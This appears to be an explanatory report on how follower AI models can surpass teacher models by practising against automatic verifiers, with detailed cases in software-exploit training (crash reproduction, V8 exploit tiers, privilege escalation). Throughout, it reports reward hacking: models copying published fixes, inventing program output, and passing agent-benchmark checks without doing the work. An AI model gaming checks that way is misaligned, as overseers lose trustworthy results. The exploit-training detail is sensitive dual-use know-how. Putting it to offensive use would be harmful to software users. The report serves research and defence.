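# Which dangerous AI capabilities can be checked automatically, and what that lets follower models learn on their own

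## Teacher models, follower models and success that can be checked

AI developers often train new models on the answers of stronger ones. A model trained this way can learn much of what the stronger model can do. Whether it then surpasses the stronger model depends largely on feedback about which of its attempts worked. In some dangerous fields a computer can give that feedback almost immediately, while in others someone has to run an experiment.

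Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese electronics company's account of how it trained its latest models, describes a task with quick feedback. The model receives the source code of a real program, a copy that runs, and the description of a known bug. It has to write an input, for instance a malformed file, that makes the program crash at exactly that bug. Complex programs can crash in dozens of other places, so a crash alone proves little. Xiaomi therefore uses sanitizers, which are checks that a compiler builds into a program so that it halts with an error report when, say, it reads past the end of a block of memory. A simple rule then checks that the type of error and the function in which the program crashed match those in the report on file. The rule gives the same result every time, and Xiaomi calls the computation it needs trivial. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for such bugs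 in open-source software, supplies tens of thousands of confirmed cases to practice on.

No person takes part in the verdict. In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026), which concerns AI agents that look for software flaws, a server runs each submitted input in a fresh, isolated copy of the program and returns whether it crashed. The check lasts about as long as the program runs, but finding the input takes much longer. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a test built from 1,507 bugs of this type, cites earlier research in which human experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on the whole practice stage for its larger model. Grading took 12.7% of that, or roughly $330,000, and this share covers every kind of task in the run, including design work that another AI model had to judge.

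Laboratory work is slower to judge, even when the result is easy to see. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and gave it the harmless task of finding a cheaper recipe for making a protein outside living cells. The protein was a standard test molecule that glows green, so an instrument can measure the yield from its brightness. Few results in biology are as easy to measure, yet each mixture still had to incubate for about 20 hours first.

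The measurements were also noisy. At first, the yields of identical mixtures on one plate had a standard deviation of more than 40% of their mean. Staff changed some of the stock solutions, which brought the typical figure down to 17%. Yields also depended on the container. The cheapest recipe per gram yielded 3.04 grams per liter in small tubes but only 0.29 in the tiny wells the robots used for screening.

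Smith and colleagues report six rounds of experiments over six months, covering 29,527 recipes. (OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives a higher figure, more than 36,000.) The best recipe produced the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the best published result of $698. At the price of that earlier recipe, the ingredients for one reaction cost about three cents, so most of the experiments' expense presumably went on robots, staff and time. People still prepared the reagents, loaded the machines and improved the protocol between rounds.

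The difference in the number of attempts is larger than the difference in waiting time suggests. Each step of Xiaomi's training run uses about 25,000 attempts, 16 at each of 1,568 tasks, to adjust the model. The robotic laboratory needed half a year to test a similar number of recipes. Only some of Xiaomi's tasks are security tasks.

### The basic terms

A *teacher* is a stronger model whose outputs another developer trains on. A *follower* is a model, or its developer, that trails the strongest models and may learn from their outputs. *Distillation* is training one model on the outputs of another. For example, a strong model (the teacher) writes full solutions to ten thousand algebra problems, and a developer then adjusts a weaker model (the follower) until it tends to write the same solutions. Much distillation is uncontroversial. Xiaomi, for instance, has released a small model, MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B,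 that it distilled from its own MiMo-V2.6 series. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) calls the follower a "student" and uses "distillation attack" for when a rival collects a closed model's reasoning in bulk in order to copy it.

Xiaomi's small model is also an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters (the numbers set during training) anyone can download, run and modify. Users can reach a closed model only through its owner's service, where the owner can refuse a request or suspend an account. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some *lag*, the time followers take to reach a capability level after the strongest models do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which surveys models released up to October 2025, uses outside data to put the general lag of open models at four to eight months.

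In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model makes many attempts, an automatic check determines which ones earn a reward, and training makes attempts like those more likely. In the crash task, only an input that triggers the right bug earns the reward. If all 16 attempts at a task pass, or all 16 fail, Xiaomi drops the group because it has no contrast between good and bad attempts to learn from.

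The *verifier* is whatever decides whether an attempt succeeded. It can be a program, like Xiaomi's matching rule, a measurement, like the brightness of the protein, or a person. Where the real test is slow or expensive, a developer may use a *soft verifier*, a model that predicts whether an attempt would succeed. AISI does something close to this when it tests whether models can write laboratory protocols. An AI judge scores each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means that the protocol lacks at least one essential component. AISI then tries selected protocols in a real laboratory, which is called *wet-lab confirmation*. For cyberattacks, testers can instead measure a model's ability to carry out an attack in a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network.

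Even exact verifiers can be fooled. *Reward hacking* means passing the verifier's check without doing the intended task. Xiaomi gives the example of a model that had to repair a bug in pytest, a tool for testing software. The model set out to install a newer release and read the published fix there. Code copied this way would pass the tests, but the model would have learned to look up answers.

A model's skill is different from its *uplift*, which is how much it improves a person's chance of completing a task compared with other help, such as a web search. When AISI asked people without a scientific background to write protocols for recovering a virus, those with access to leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one compared with those who had only the internet.

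Companies can hold followers back with *output protection*, measures that stop others from training on a model's answers, such as blocking topics, hiding reasoning and checking accounts. The services that sell access to GPT, Claude and Gemini, for example, return a summary of the model's reasoning and hide the full text. Governments can use *export controls*, limits on sending chips, equipment, models or know-how to particular countries or buyers. A government might forbid the sale of its fastest AI chips to buyers in a rival country. Chip controls restrict how much a follower can practice rather than what it can copy, because practice on Xiaomi's scale occupies thousands of processors in a single run.

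### The argument in five claims

The argument that follower models will gain some dangerous capabilities on their own, and sooner in some fields than in others, combines five claims. Any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

1. *Imitation alone tends to stop near the teacher's level.* Distillation pushes a follower toward whatever the teacher would have produced. Where the teacher fails, the follower has no correct answer to copy. A developer who collects answers from several teachers might combine their strengths, so the limit is a tendency and may be a loose one.

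2. *Practice against a verifier can go further.* A crash check accepts any input that works, whether or not the teacher could have found it. Javaheri and colleagues trained models on the same mathematics questions by distillation and by reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning gave the better scores in almost every case. Models that went through distillation first and reinforcement learning afterwards did best of all. Other researchers have found distillation to be the stronger of the two methods, and Javaheri and colleagues could afford the combined training only for small models, with at most 3 billion parameters. Beating a distilled copy is also a lower bar than beating the teacher, and it is the teacher that a follower would have to beat.

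3. *Hazardous domains differ in whether a cheap verifier exists.* The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, lists five properties that make a task easy to train on. People agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict tracks the quality of the solution closely, and a grader can rank solutions by how good they are. The crash task has all of these except the ranking, because an input either triggers the bug or fails to. The protein task does have a ranking, in grams per liter, but each check takes most of a day and the answer is noisy. Some questions are worse still. Wei's example is a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence and which would take years to test.

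4. *Followers should therefore overtake first in the easily checked domains.* Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He supports it by pointing out that most benchmarks that researchers have proposed are easy to verify and that AI has solved them. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because, as Wei himself observes, a benchmark without an easy check would struggle to become popular, which leaves few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison. The word "overtake" also needs care. The developers of the strongest models can practice against the same verifiers, often with more computing power. A follower might pass the particular model that it copied from and still trail that model's successor.

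5. *The easily checked domains may or may not be the domains of greatest harm.* Triggering a crash is an early step toward an attack, and Xiaomi describes it as a skill that underlies the writing of working exploits. Defenders use the same skill. In the course of their work on CyberGym, Wang and colleagues found 34 previously unknown flaws with AI agents and reported them to the software's maintainers. A protocol for a dangerous pathogen could lead to harm that no software update would repair, but someone has to try the protocol in a laboratory to learn whether it works.

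### Why governments care

The argument bears on a dispute between the United States and China. In an advisory of September 8, 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models, and described distillation as the core of those companies' AI development (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusation was baseless and that American companies also use distillation, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026).

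A company that has learned how to run reinforcement learning can keep training models that way after it stops copying others, and the agencies list reinforcement learning among the capabilities that Moonshot AI drew from American models. On the day of the advisory, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese developers distill American models and "can never get ahead of us", AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports. His conclusion follows if the Chinese companies only imitate, but it doesn't account for training they can continue on their own.

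## How a follower can improve past its teacher

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards repeats a short cycle over thousands of tasks. The cycle needs a model, tasks and a verifier, but no teacher.

### The training loop

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle in four steps for GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used version of the method.

1. The model receives a task, such as an equation to solve, and writes a group of attempts. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
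2. The verifier scores each attempt, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. The training program compares each score with the group's average.
4. The program adjusts the model's parameters so that attempts above the average become more probable and attempts below it become less probable.

The next task then goes to the slightly changed model.

For a group of G attempts with scores r₁ to r_G, the *advantage* of attempt i is its score minus the group mean:

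Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄, where r̄ = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G) / G

If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the mean score is 0.25, so each pass has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. GRPO also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which gives rare successes more weight. A pass has a normalized advantage of about +1.7 when 4 of 16 attempts pass, and about +3.9 when only one does.

The adjustment in the fourth step is

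Δθ = η · (1/G) · Σ Aᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Here θ is the model's parameters, η is the step size, and π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model writes attempt yᵢ when given task x. The term ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction to move the parameters to make that attempt more probable. The update moves them in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. When every attempt in a group gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the parameters don't change, so Xiaomi discards such groups.

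### Covering the teacher's answers or concentrating on correct ones

Distillation has a different target. Let T(y) be the probability that the teacher gives answer y, and F(y) the probability that the follower does. Training lowers the sum

D = Σ T(y) · log [T(y) / F(y)]

over all possible answers, which reaches zero when the two models behave identically. Suppose that a teacher solves a certain kind of equation by factoring in 60% of its attempts and by completing the square in 25%, and that it guesses wrongly in the other 15%. A perfect copy will also guess wrongly 15% of the time.

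D is much larger for some faults than for others. If the follower completes the square only once in a thousand attempts and otherwise keeps the teacher's proportions, D is about 1.2. If 5% of its attempts are nonsense that the teacher would never write and the rest match the teacher's proportions, D is only about 0.05. Distillation therefore trains the follower to give some probability to everything the teacher does, but only weakly discourages stray errors.

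Reinforcement learning concentrates probability instead. Javaheri and colleagues prove that one common form of it, which includes a bonus for variety, amounts to lowering a similar sum with the two models' roles reversed. An imaginary teacher that spreads its probability evenly over correct answers replaces the real one. Wrong answers add a lot to this sum because the imaginary teacher almost never gives them, but leaving out one of two correct methods adds only about 0.7. A follower trained this way may therefore settle on a single method that works. In Rad and colleagues' idealized model, the correct method that was most probable at the start ends up with all the probability.

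An ideal teacher that is always right is better than any real one, so this kind of training has no built-in reason to stop at the real teacher's level. But the follower can learn only from its own attempts, so if it never produces a correct answer, the program has no correct answer to make more probable.

### The Oxford experiments

Javaheri and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford, compared the two methods in a September 2026 paper. They used eight base models (models that had not yet had this kind of training) with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. For distillation, a teacher wrote one solution to each mathematics question, and the follower trained on these solutions once. The teacher was usually a 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of test problems (GSM8K,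 Minerva Math and MATH500).

| Follower (billions of parameters) | Base model | Distillation only | Reinforcement learning only | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5) | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Gemma (2) | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
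| Qwen2.5 (7) | 70.0% | 80.1% | 82.2% | not run |
| Qwen2.5-Math (7) | 65.2% | 84.7% | 79.3% | not run |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 16.1% | 36.6% | 64.7% | not run |

Reinforcement learning beat distillation in seven models, by 1 to 28 points. Distilling before reinforcement learning added only 0.5 to 1.3 points over reinforcement learning alone for the three Qwen models tested both ways, but more than 6 points for Gemma and Llama.

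The exception, Qwen2.5-Math, had a habit of answering questions by writing a Python program and then making up the program's output. The invented output was often right, so reinforcement learning strengthened the habit. Distillation on the teacher's solutions, which contained no code, removed it.

A developer could also try discarding the teacher's wrong answers. Javaheri and colleagues had the teacher try each question eight times and kept one correct solution. This raised the distilled scores of the 0.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models by less than a point. The 1.5-billion model's score fell from 61.1% to 42.9%, but its reinforcement-learning score also differs between the two tables, so the runs may not be comparable. Training on the filtered solutions did not beat reinforcement learning for any of the three models.

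Accuracy measures success on a single attempt. *Pass@k* measures how often a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts, a rough guide to which problems it can solve at all. Unlike on accuracy, the distilled models did better on pass@k than those trained only by reinforcement learning when given many attempts, up to 128. The combined training sometimes did better than both.

None of this shows a follower overtaking its teacher. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 41.6% after both kinds of training, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model that taught it scored 64.6%. In a side experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model learned from a copy of itself that had already been trained by reinforcement learning, and scored 80.4% to the copy's 82.2%. These results fit the claim that imitation stops near the teacher's level, but the models are small and the tasks are all mathematics. For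 32-billion-parameter models, Javaheri and colleagues could only compare versions that others had trained. One trained by reinforcement learning scored 93.6%, and one distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.4%. A second reinforcement-learning model, which may have practiced on questions that were too easy, scored 85.1%.

*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports training curves consistent with a ceiling on imitation. Distillation improved the models quickly, but then progress stalled or reversed, whereas reinforcement learning improved them slowly and for longer. Training on the sum of the two objectives still led to a decline late in training. In this kind of distillation, the teacher rates every word of the follower's own answers. That requires the teacher's internal probabilities, which a developer copying a closed model through its public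 service would not normally have.

### Getting the first success

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt. The chance that a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶, which is about 0.16% for p = 0.01% and about 15% for p = 1%. In a run that sets 1,568 tasks at each step, as Xiaomi's does, two or three groups per step would contain a success if p were 0.01% for every task, and about 230 would if p were 1%.

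Even after the first success, progress is slow while successes are rare. In Rad and colleagues' idealized model, which assumes a perfect verifier, the success rate p rises at a speed proportional to [p(1 − p)]^1.5. It therefore rises almost 1,000 times faster at p = 1% than at p = 0.01%, and it doesn't rise at all at p = 0.

A teacher's examples can raise p from nearly zero to a level high enough for the loop to work, and a few may be enough. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They sampled 256 answers to each problem to see which ones a model could solve. They then picked 20 problems near the limit of its ability, half just inside it and half just outside, and had a teacher write worked solutions. They trained the model briefly on these solutions,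 followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, and went through the whole procedure three times.

Training with the teacher's help raised pass@256, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 256 attempts, by 9.8 percentage points on average. Reinforcement learning without that help lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, there were 538 cases in which a base model failed a test problem on all 256 attempts. The trained models could solve 226 of these. They failed in 350 cases in total, so they must have lost 38 that the base models could solve. Cai and colleagues also chose practice problems to suit each model's level, so the teacher's solutions may not account for all of the improvement.

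A follower that has lost access to its teacher therefore loses this help first on new and harder tasks. It can keep practicing tasks it already sometimes completes.

### Does practice add ability?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. The dispute began in earnest with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which used mathematics, programming and questions about images to test base models against versions trained with reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more than its trained version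 when each had 128 attempts per problem.

Lucky guesses could explain such a result, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 hard questions in one set, the base model had produced at least one valid line of reasoning. The base model also assigned quite high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests it could have produced them itself. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts tested. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning stays within the base model's abilities and that distillation can extend them.

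Their view has some mathematical support, because a success probability of exactly zero stays at zero. Some replies challenge the measurement. *Pass@256* is an average over many problems, and *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed each problem separately through training. Some problems with no success in 256 attempts became solvable, but the model stopped solving others it had solved before, so the average hid the gain. Training only on the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult tests.

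Other replies concern training time and the kind of task. According to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), a model first narrows to the solutions it already favors, then with longer training turns to solutions that were improbable at the start. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes new abilities to a model learning to chain small steps it can already do into solutions it did not produce before. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports success on visual puzzles that the base model never solved, however often it tried. The skills carried over to other map-reading tests, though the limits measured on artificial puzzles did not translate directly to real-world tasks.

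Part of the disagreement comes from the word "unsolvable". A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. If training later makes the model solve it regularly, researchers can call that either a new ability or an old one made reliable. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a middle position in which reinforcement learning improves what a model can already do and may produce new behavior near the limit of its abilities.

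A follower could surpass its teacher under either reading. Even if Yue and colleagues are right, it could become more reliable on tasks that both can sometimes solve. Solving tasks that the teacher cannot solve at all is harder, and would require the combinations or long training that the replies describe. Reliability matters less when attempts are easy to check, since a user can run 256 attempts and keep one that passes.

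Developers can combine distillation with reinforcement learning. According to Javaheri and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 in three cycles. It used distillation to give the model a start, trained it with reinforcement learning, and then had the improved model write better examples for the next round of distillation. Because the teacher in the later rounds was an earlier version of the same model, the process could continue without anyone else's model. Javaheri and colleagues expect a company that copies a closed model to replace some or all of the starting examples with that model's answers. They also ran a second round of distillation and reinforcement learning on one of their own small models, with harder questions, and its scores rose again.

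### What a verifier needs

Six properties determine how well a verifier can drive this loop. They overlap with Wei's list, but here each follows from how the loop works.

- *Low cost.* A step like Xiaomi's uses about 25,000 checks, so at a dollar per check every step would cost $25,000.
- *Speed.* The program can't adjust the model until the scores are in. With a 20-hour test like the one for the glowing protein, 100 steps in a row would take almost three months, even with unlimited equipment.
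- *Accuracy.* The program makes every attempt that the verifier accepts more probable, including the wrong ones.
- *Many tasks.* The Oxford followers practiced on about 8,000 questions, and one of the coding models that Yue and colleagues examined had practiced on 12,000 programming problems.
- *Credit for partial progress.* If 16 attempts all fail but some come closer than others, a graded score still gives the program a contrast to work with. A score of 0 or 1 does not.
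- *Closeness to the real goal.* The loop improves whatever the verifier measures, and a perfectly accurate check of the wrong thing will produce a model that is good at the wrong thing.

The last two can conflict with accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors and shows how this happens. Some developers give partial credit by having a second model grade each step of the reasoning. In one study in the review, 43% of the improvement under such a grader vanished when the researchers reworded the answers, so the model had partly learned to write in a style that the grader scored highly. In another, the task was to find the rule behind a set of labels, but a program checked only whether the model had labeled the examples correctly. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one model listed the labels one by one instead of finding the rule, even though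 the check itself made no mistakes.

### The effect of errors

A verifier's false passes matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 attempts really succeed, and a verifier detects 95% of those successes. If it also passes 5% of failures, it accepts 95 successes and 495 failures, so only about 16% of the accepted attempts are genuine. If it passes only 0.1% of failures, it accepts about 10 of them, and about 91% of the accepted attempts are genuine.

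If a developer trained a model to copy the attempts that the first verifier accepts, most of the training examples would be failures. The loop tolerates these errors better because it also lowers the probability of the attempts that the verifier rejects, which include 9,405 of the 9,900 failures. Rad and colleagues show that, when errors are random, whether the model improves depends on J, the share of successes detected minus the share of failures passed. The model improves if J is above zero, stays the same at zero and gets worse below it. J is 0.90 for the first verifier and 0.949 for the second, so the model improves with either. By their formulas, it learns about 2.4 times as fast with the second at this success rate.

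They tested the prediction by adding random errors to the scores of a 3-billion-parameter model that was learning to write Python programs, and the turning point came where they expected. In practice, training ends before the slower learner catches up. According to Gupta and Joshi's review, the model finished at about 15 or 16% accuracy with J at 0.3, compared with 20.8% with clean scores, and false passes did more damage than false rejections.

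Errors that a model can trigger on purpose are much worse. In one controlled experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, the verifier wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". Including the word earned a full reward every time and was easier than writing a correct solution, so training made such answers more and more common. Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier. When the trick worked only half the time, the model didn't learn it.

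Real verifiers have such gaps too, and their size depends on the type of checker. On one set of mathematics problems, a program that compared final answers passed no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. A language model judge passed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. If only 1% of attempts were correct, about 2.5% of the answers that judge accepted would be correct. In another study, a model trained against a judge that tended to accept certain opening phrases came to reply with little more than "Thought Process:" in 94% of cases.

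A fixed verifier can also become less accurate during training as the model it checks improves. Gupta and Joshi cite one that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one, whose mistakes were presumably more plausible. Error rates measured before training can therefore be too low.

### Reward hacking in practice

Testing a model's work by running a program has gaps too, though it looks safer than asking a model for its opinion. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, audited 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks for terminal agents, models that work by typing commands into a computer. An automatic check decides whether the agent has done each task. The researchers told three leading models to look for ways to pass the check without doing the work, and did not show them the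 checking code.

The models passed 4,848 times. Another model reviewed those runs and classed 3,632 of them, about 75%, as hacks. These hacks came from 409 tasks, or 22% of all tasks. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used test of leading models, 47 of the 89 tasks could be hacked. The researchers checked the first 49 hackable tasks by hand and agreed with the reviewing model on all of them.

The models were told to cheat, so these figures measure how weak the checks are and are little evidence of how often a model cheats unprompted. They still matter for training, because even when a model isn't told to cheat, one attempt in a group may happen to exploit a weakness in the check, and the program will reward it like any other success.

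Developers can close many of the holes in these checks. Zeng and colleagues moved each check into a separate environment that the agent could not alter, then repeatedly had one cheap model attack the check and another repair it. On 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, this cut the attack success rate of Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, from 69.9% to 12.1%. But when Opus 5 could read the checking code, it succeeded in 63.1% of attempts, down from 99.3%.

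The repairs also needed checking. When the researchers left out the tests that confirmed honest solutions still passed, Opus 5's success rate on honest attempts was 71.2%, compared with 91.2% with those tests included. A check that is very easy to run can therefore be hard to build, and a follower can learn from one only by building it or finding one that somebody else has already made reliable.

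## Software exploits, where a program can check success

Other people have already built many automatic checks for attacks on software. The target is a program, so a second program can run it, feed it the input the model wrote and record what happens. How much that record proves depends on how far the attack got.

### From a crash to full control

Many serious flaws involve memory. A running program keeps its data at numbered addresses, and a flaw can let an unusual input read or change data at addresses it should not have access to. Often the program crashes. In the worst case, the person who wrote the input can take control of the program and run their own code on the computer. Attackers usually do this in steps, and a program can check the result of each one.

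*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) turns these steps into 16 yes-or-no checks in five tiers. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and Edge. V8 has a *sandbox*, a closed-off region of memory meant to keep damage inside it from spreading to the rest of the program.

| Tier | Checks | What the model has to do | How the grader decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the flaw | 2 | Make V8 run the function and lines that the later repair changed | A special build of V8 records which lines ran |
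| Trigger it | 3 | Make the flawed version fail where the repaired one doesn't | The grader runs the same input on both versions and compares the outcomes |
| Control memory inside the sandbox | 4 | Read and change chosen data in the closed-off region | The grader hides a random number there and checks whether the model's code returns it |
| Control memory outside the sandbox | 5 | Read and change data anywhere in the program, and find out where its parts are | The grader repeats the test with secrets outside the region |
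| Take over | 2 | Send the program to an address the model could not know in advance, then run code of its choice | A detector inside the engine registers that it happened |

The model receives a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixes it. It has up to 300 turns, each consisting of some reasoning and one action. It can change and rebuild its own copy of V8, but the grader always uses an unmodified one. The random numbers change with every submission, so an old answer won't pass. Printing the expected number doesn't help, because the results travel through a separate channel. The model can submit as often as it likes, but it sees only which checks it has passed.

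Many earlier tests counted a crash as success. The public models that Lee and Brumley tested routinely triggered crashes, but only one got past the sandbox, and it did so on only one flaw.

In training, a ladder like this would give credit for partial progress, which a plain crash check does not. But 41 flaws are far too few to train on, and each one takes work to prepare. Lee and Brumley supply nine builds of V8 per flaw, and Lee confirmed by hand that each flaw was exploitable, according to *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* (Brumley, 2026), the written version of a talk. Brumley, who also works for the security company Bugcrowd, says he has supplied some partner companies with up to 10,000 training environments a month. If so, a developer with money may be able to buy the checks instead of building them.

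### Xiaomi's choice of task and verifier

Xiaomi has published one of the most detailed accounts of a follower model practicing against this kind of check. It trained MiMo-V2.6 on the second tier, the crash task, partly because the skill is useful later in an attack and partly because OSS-Fuzz has tens of thousands of confirmed cases, more than are available for any other security task.

Xiaomi rejected the verifier that Wang and colleagues used in CyberGym, which accepts an input if it crashes the flawed program but not the repaired one. Some repairs are incomplete, so a correct input crashes both versions and the verifier rejects it. Wang and colleagues found 18 incomplete repairs through their work on CyberGym. The two versions may also differ in ways unrelated to the flaw, and any of those differences can change the verdict. Lee and Brumley also compare versions in their second tier,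 but a person can investigate odd verdicts on their 41 flaws, which would be impossible for tens of thousands.

Xiaomi also ruled out a language model as judge, because such a judge can accept an input on one run and reject the same input on the next. Xiaomi instead checks whether the error type and crash location match the report on file. The location is the topmost function on the crash's list of active functions that belongs to the project's own code.

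The task description comes from the same report and names the exact error type and function, so it can't contradict the check. A language model wrote CyberGym's descriptions, and Xiaomi found that they were often too vague or wrong. Xiaomi's models can also run the program and watch its memory, as a human researcher would, whereas CyberGym doesn't provide the compiled program.

The matching rule can still make mistakes. One flaw may crash a program in different functions depending on the input, and the rule would then reject some correct answers. Two flaws in the same function may produce the same type of error, and the rule would accept a crash from either one. The second mistake probably does little harm in training, because the model has still caused the crash it was asked for.

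A stricter check can give very different results. In *POMA*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked four models to reproduce flaws in ten pieces of real software. An input had to have the right format, produce the right behavior in the program, affect the flawed version but not the repaired one, and cause the right crash. No model produced an input that met all four conditions for any of the ten tasks. The models also had only a minimal set of tools, which lowers scores. On CyberGym, for example, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 scored 68.7% with one agent program around it and 84.0% with another.

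### Xiaomi's training run

Security tasks made up 4% of Xiaomi's practice tasks, and coding made up 68%. If every step kept those proportions, about 1,000 of the 25,000 attempts in each step were at security tasks, or about 30,000 over the 30 steps that Xiaomi charts.

Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which has about a trillion parameters, and $0.9 million for MiMo-V2.6-Flash, which has 310 billion. Most of the money for Pro went to generating attempts (43.8%) and adjusting the parameters (43.5%). If security tasks cost as much as the average task, they accounted for about $100,000 of the Pro total and $36,000 of the Flash total. These figures exclude the earlier training that gave the models their general coding ability.

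Xiaomi describes its safeguards against reward hacking mainly for coding tasks, where its models tended to look up published fixes. Before reinforcement learning, it trained the models on examples in which MiMo recognizes such a shortcut and corrects itself. It also removed leftover files and later versions of the code from the training environments and cut off internet access. A separate "hack agent" then searched each environment for remaining ways to cheat. Xiaomi fixed the loopholes the agent found and reran it until it found no more.

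Some cheating still turned up during training. Xiaomi gave zero reward to any attempt that a grading model confirmed had relied on a leaked answer. Confirmed cases stayed below 2% of attempts throughout. With 25,000 attempts per step, that means fewer than 500 confirmed cases per step, but there could have been hundreds, plus any undetected ones.

The crash task is harder to cheat on than code repair. A published repair shows roughly where the flaw is, but the model still has to produce an input that triggers it. But a published input that causes the crash would be a complete answer, so blocking internet access matters here too.

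### What Xiaomi's models gained

The previous model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored 0.0 on MiMo Cyber Bench, Xiaomi's own security test, while MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 80.2 and Flash 77.2. On CyberGym, the older model scored 40.0 and the new ones scored 94.0 and 95.1.

These gains seem overstated. They are differences between two generations of a model, so they include the effects of every other change Xiaomi made. One model solved 40% of CyberGym but nothing on Xiaomi's similar test, which suggests that Xiaomi's test contains unusually hard tasks, perhaps picked because older models failed them. Xiaomi also replaced CyberGym's checks with its own, so its scores aren't comparable with other developers' results. CyberGym and the practice tasks both draw on OSS-Fuzz, so the test closely resembles what the models practiced.

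Xiaomi's small released model gives a better measure of what practice adds. Xiaomi started from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and distilled MiMo's answers into it, about 14% of them (by tokens) on security. This raised its score on a smaller version of the security test from 5.7 to 31.3. Practice on security tasks, through reinforcement learning, then raised it to 47.0. Only the practice changed between the last two scores, although the test tasks resemble the practice tasks.

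Xiaomi has published the environments for this practice, including about 1,000 security tasks with their rule-based checks, so another developer can repeat it without building a verifier or using a stronger model.

Skill at the crash task carried over only partly to later stages of an attack. ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn a triggered flaw into a working exploit. MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 0.2, MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 17.8, and Flash scored 6.0. The two newer models were nearly equal on crashes but differed about threefold in exploit-writing.

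### A small model that learned to become administrator

A program can also check a complete attack if the attack ends in a result that is simple to check. *Privilege escalation* means starting with an ordinary user account on a computer and gaining administrator rights, which on Linux belong to an account called root. Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to do this. For each run, they placed a new random secret in a file that only root can read, and they counted the attempt as successful once the check could read the secret.

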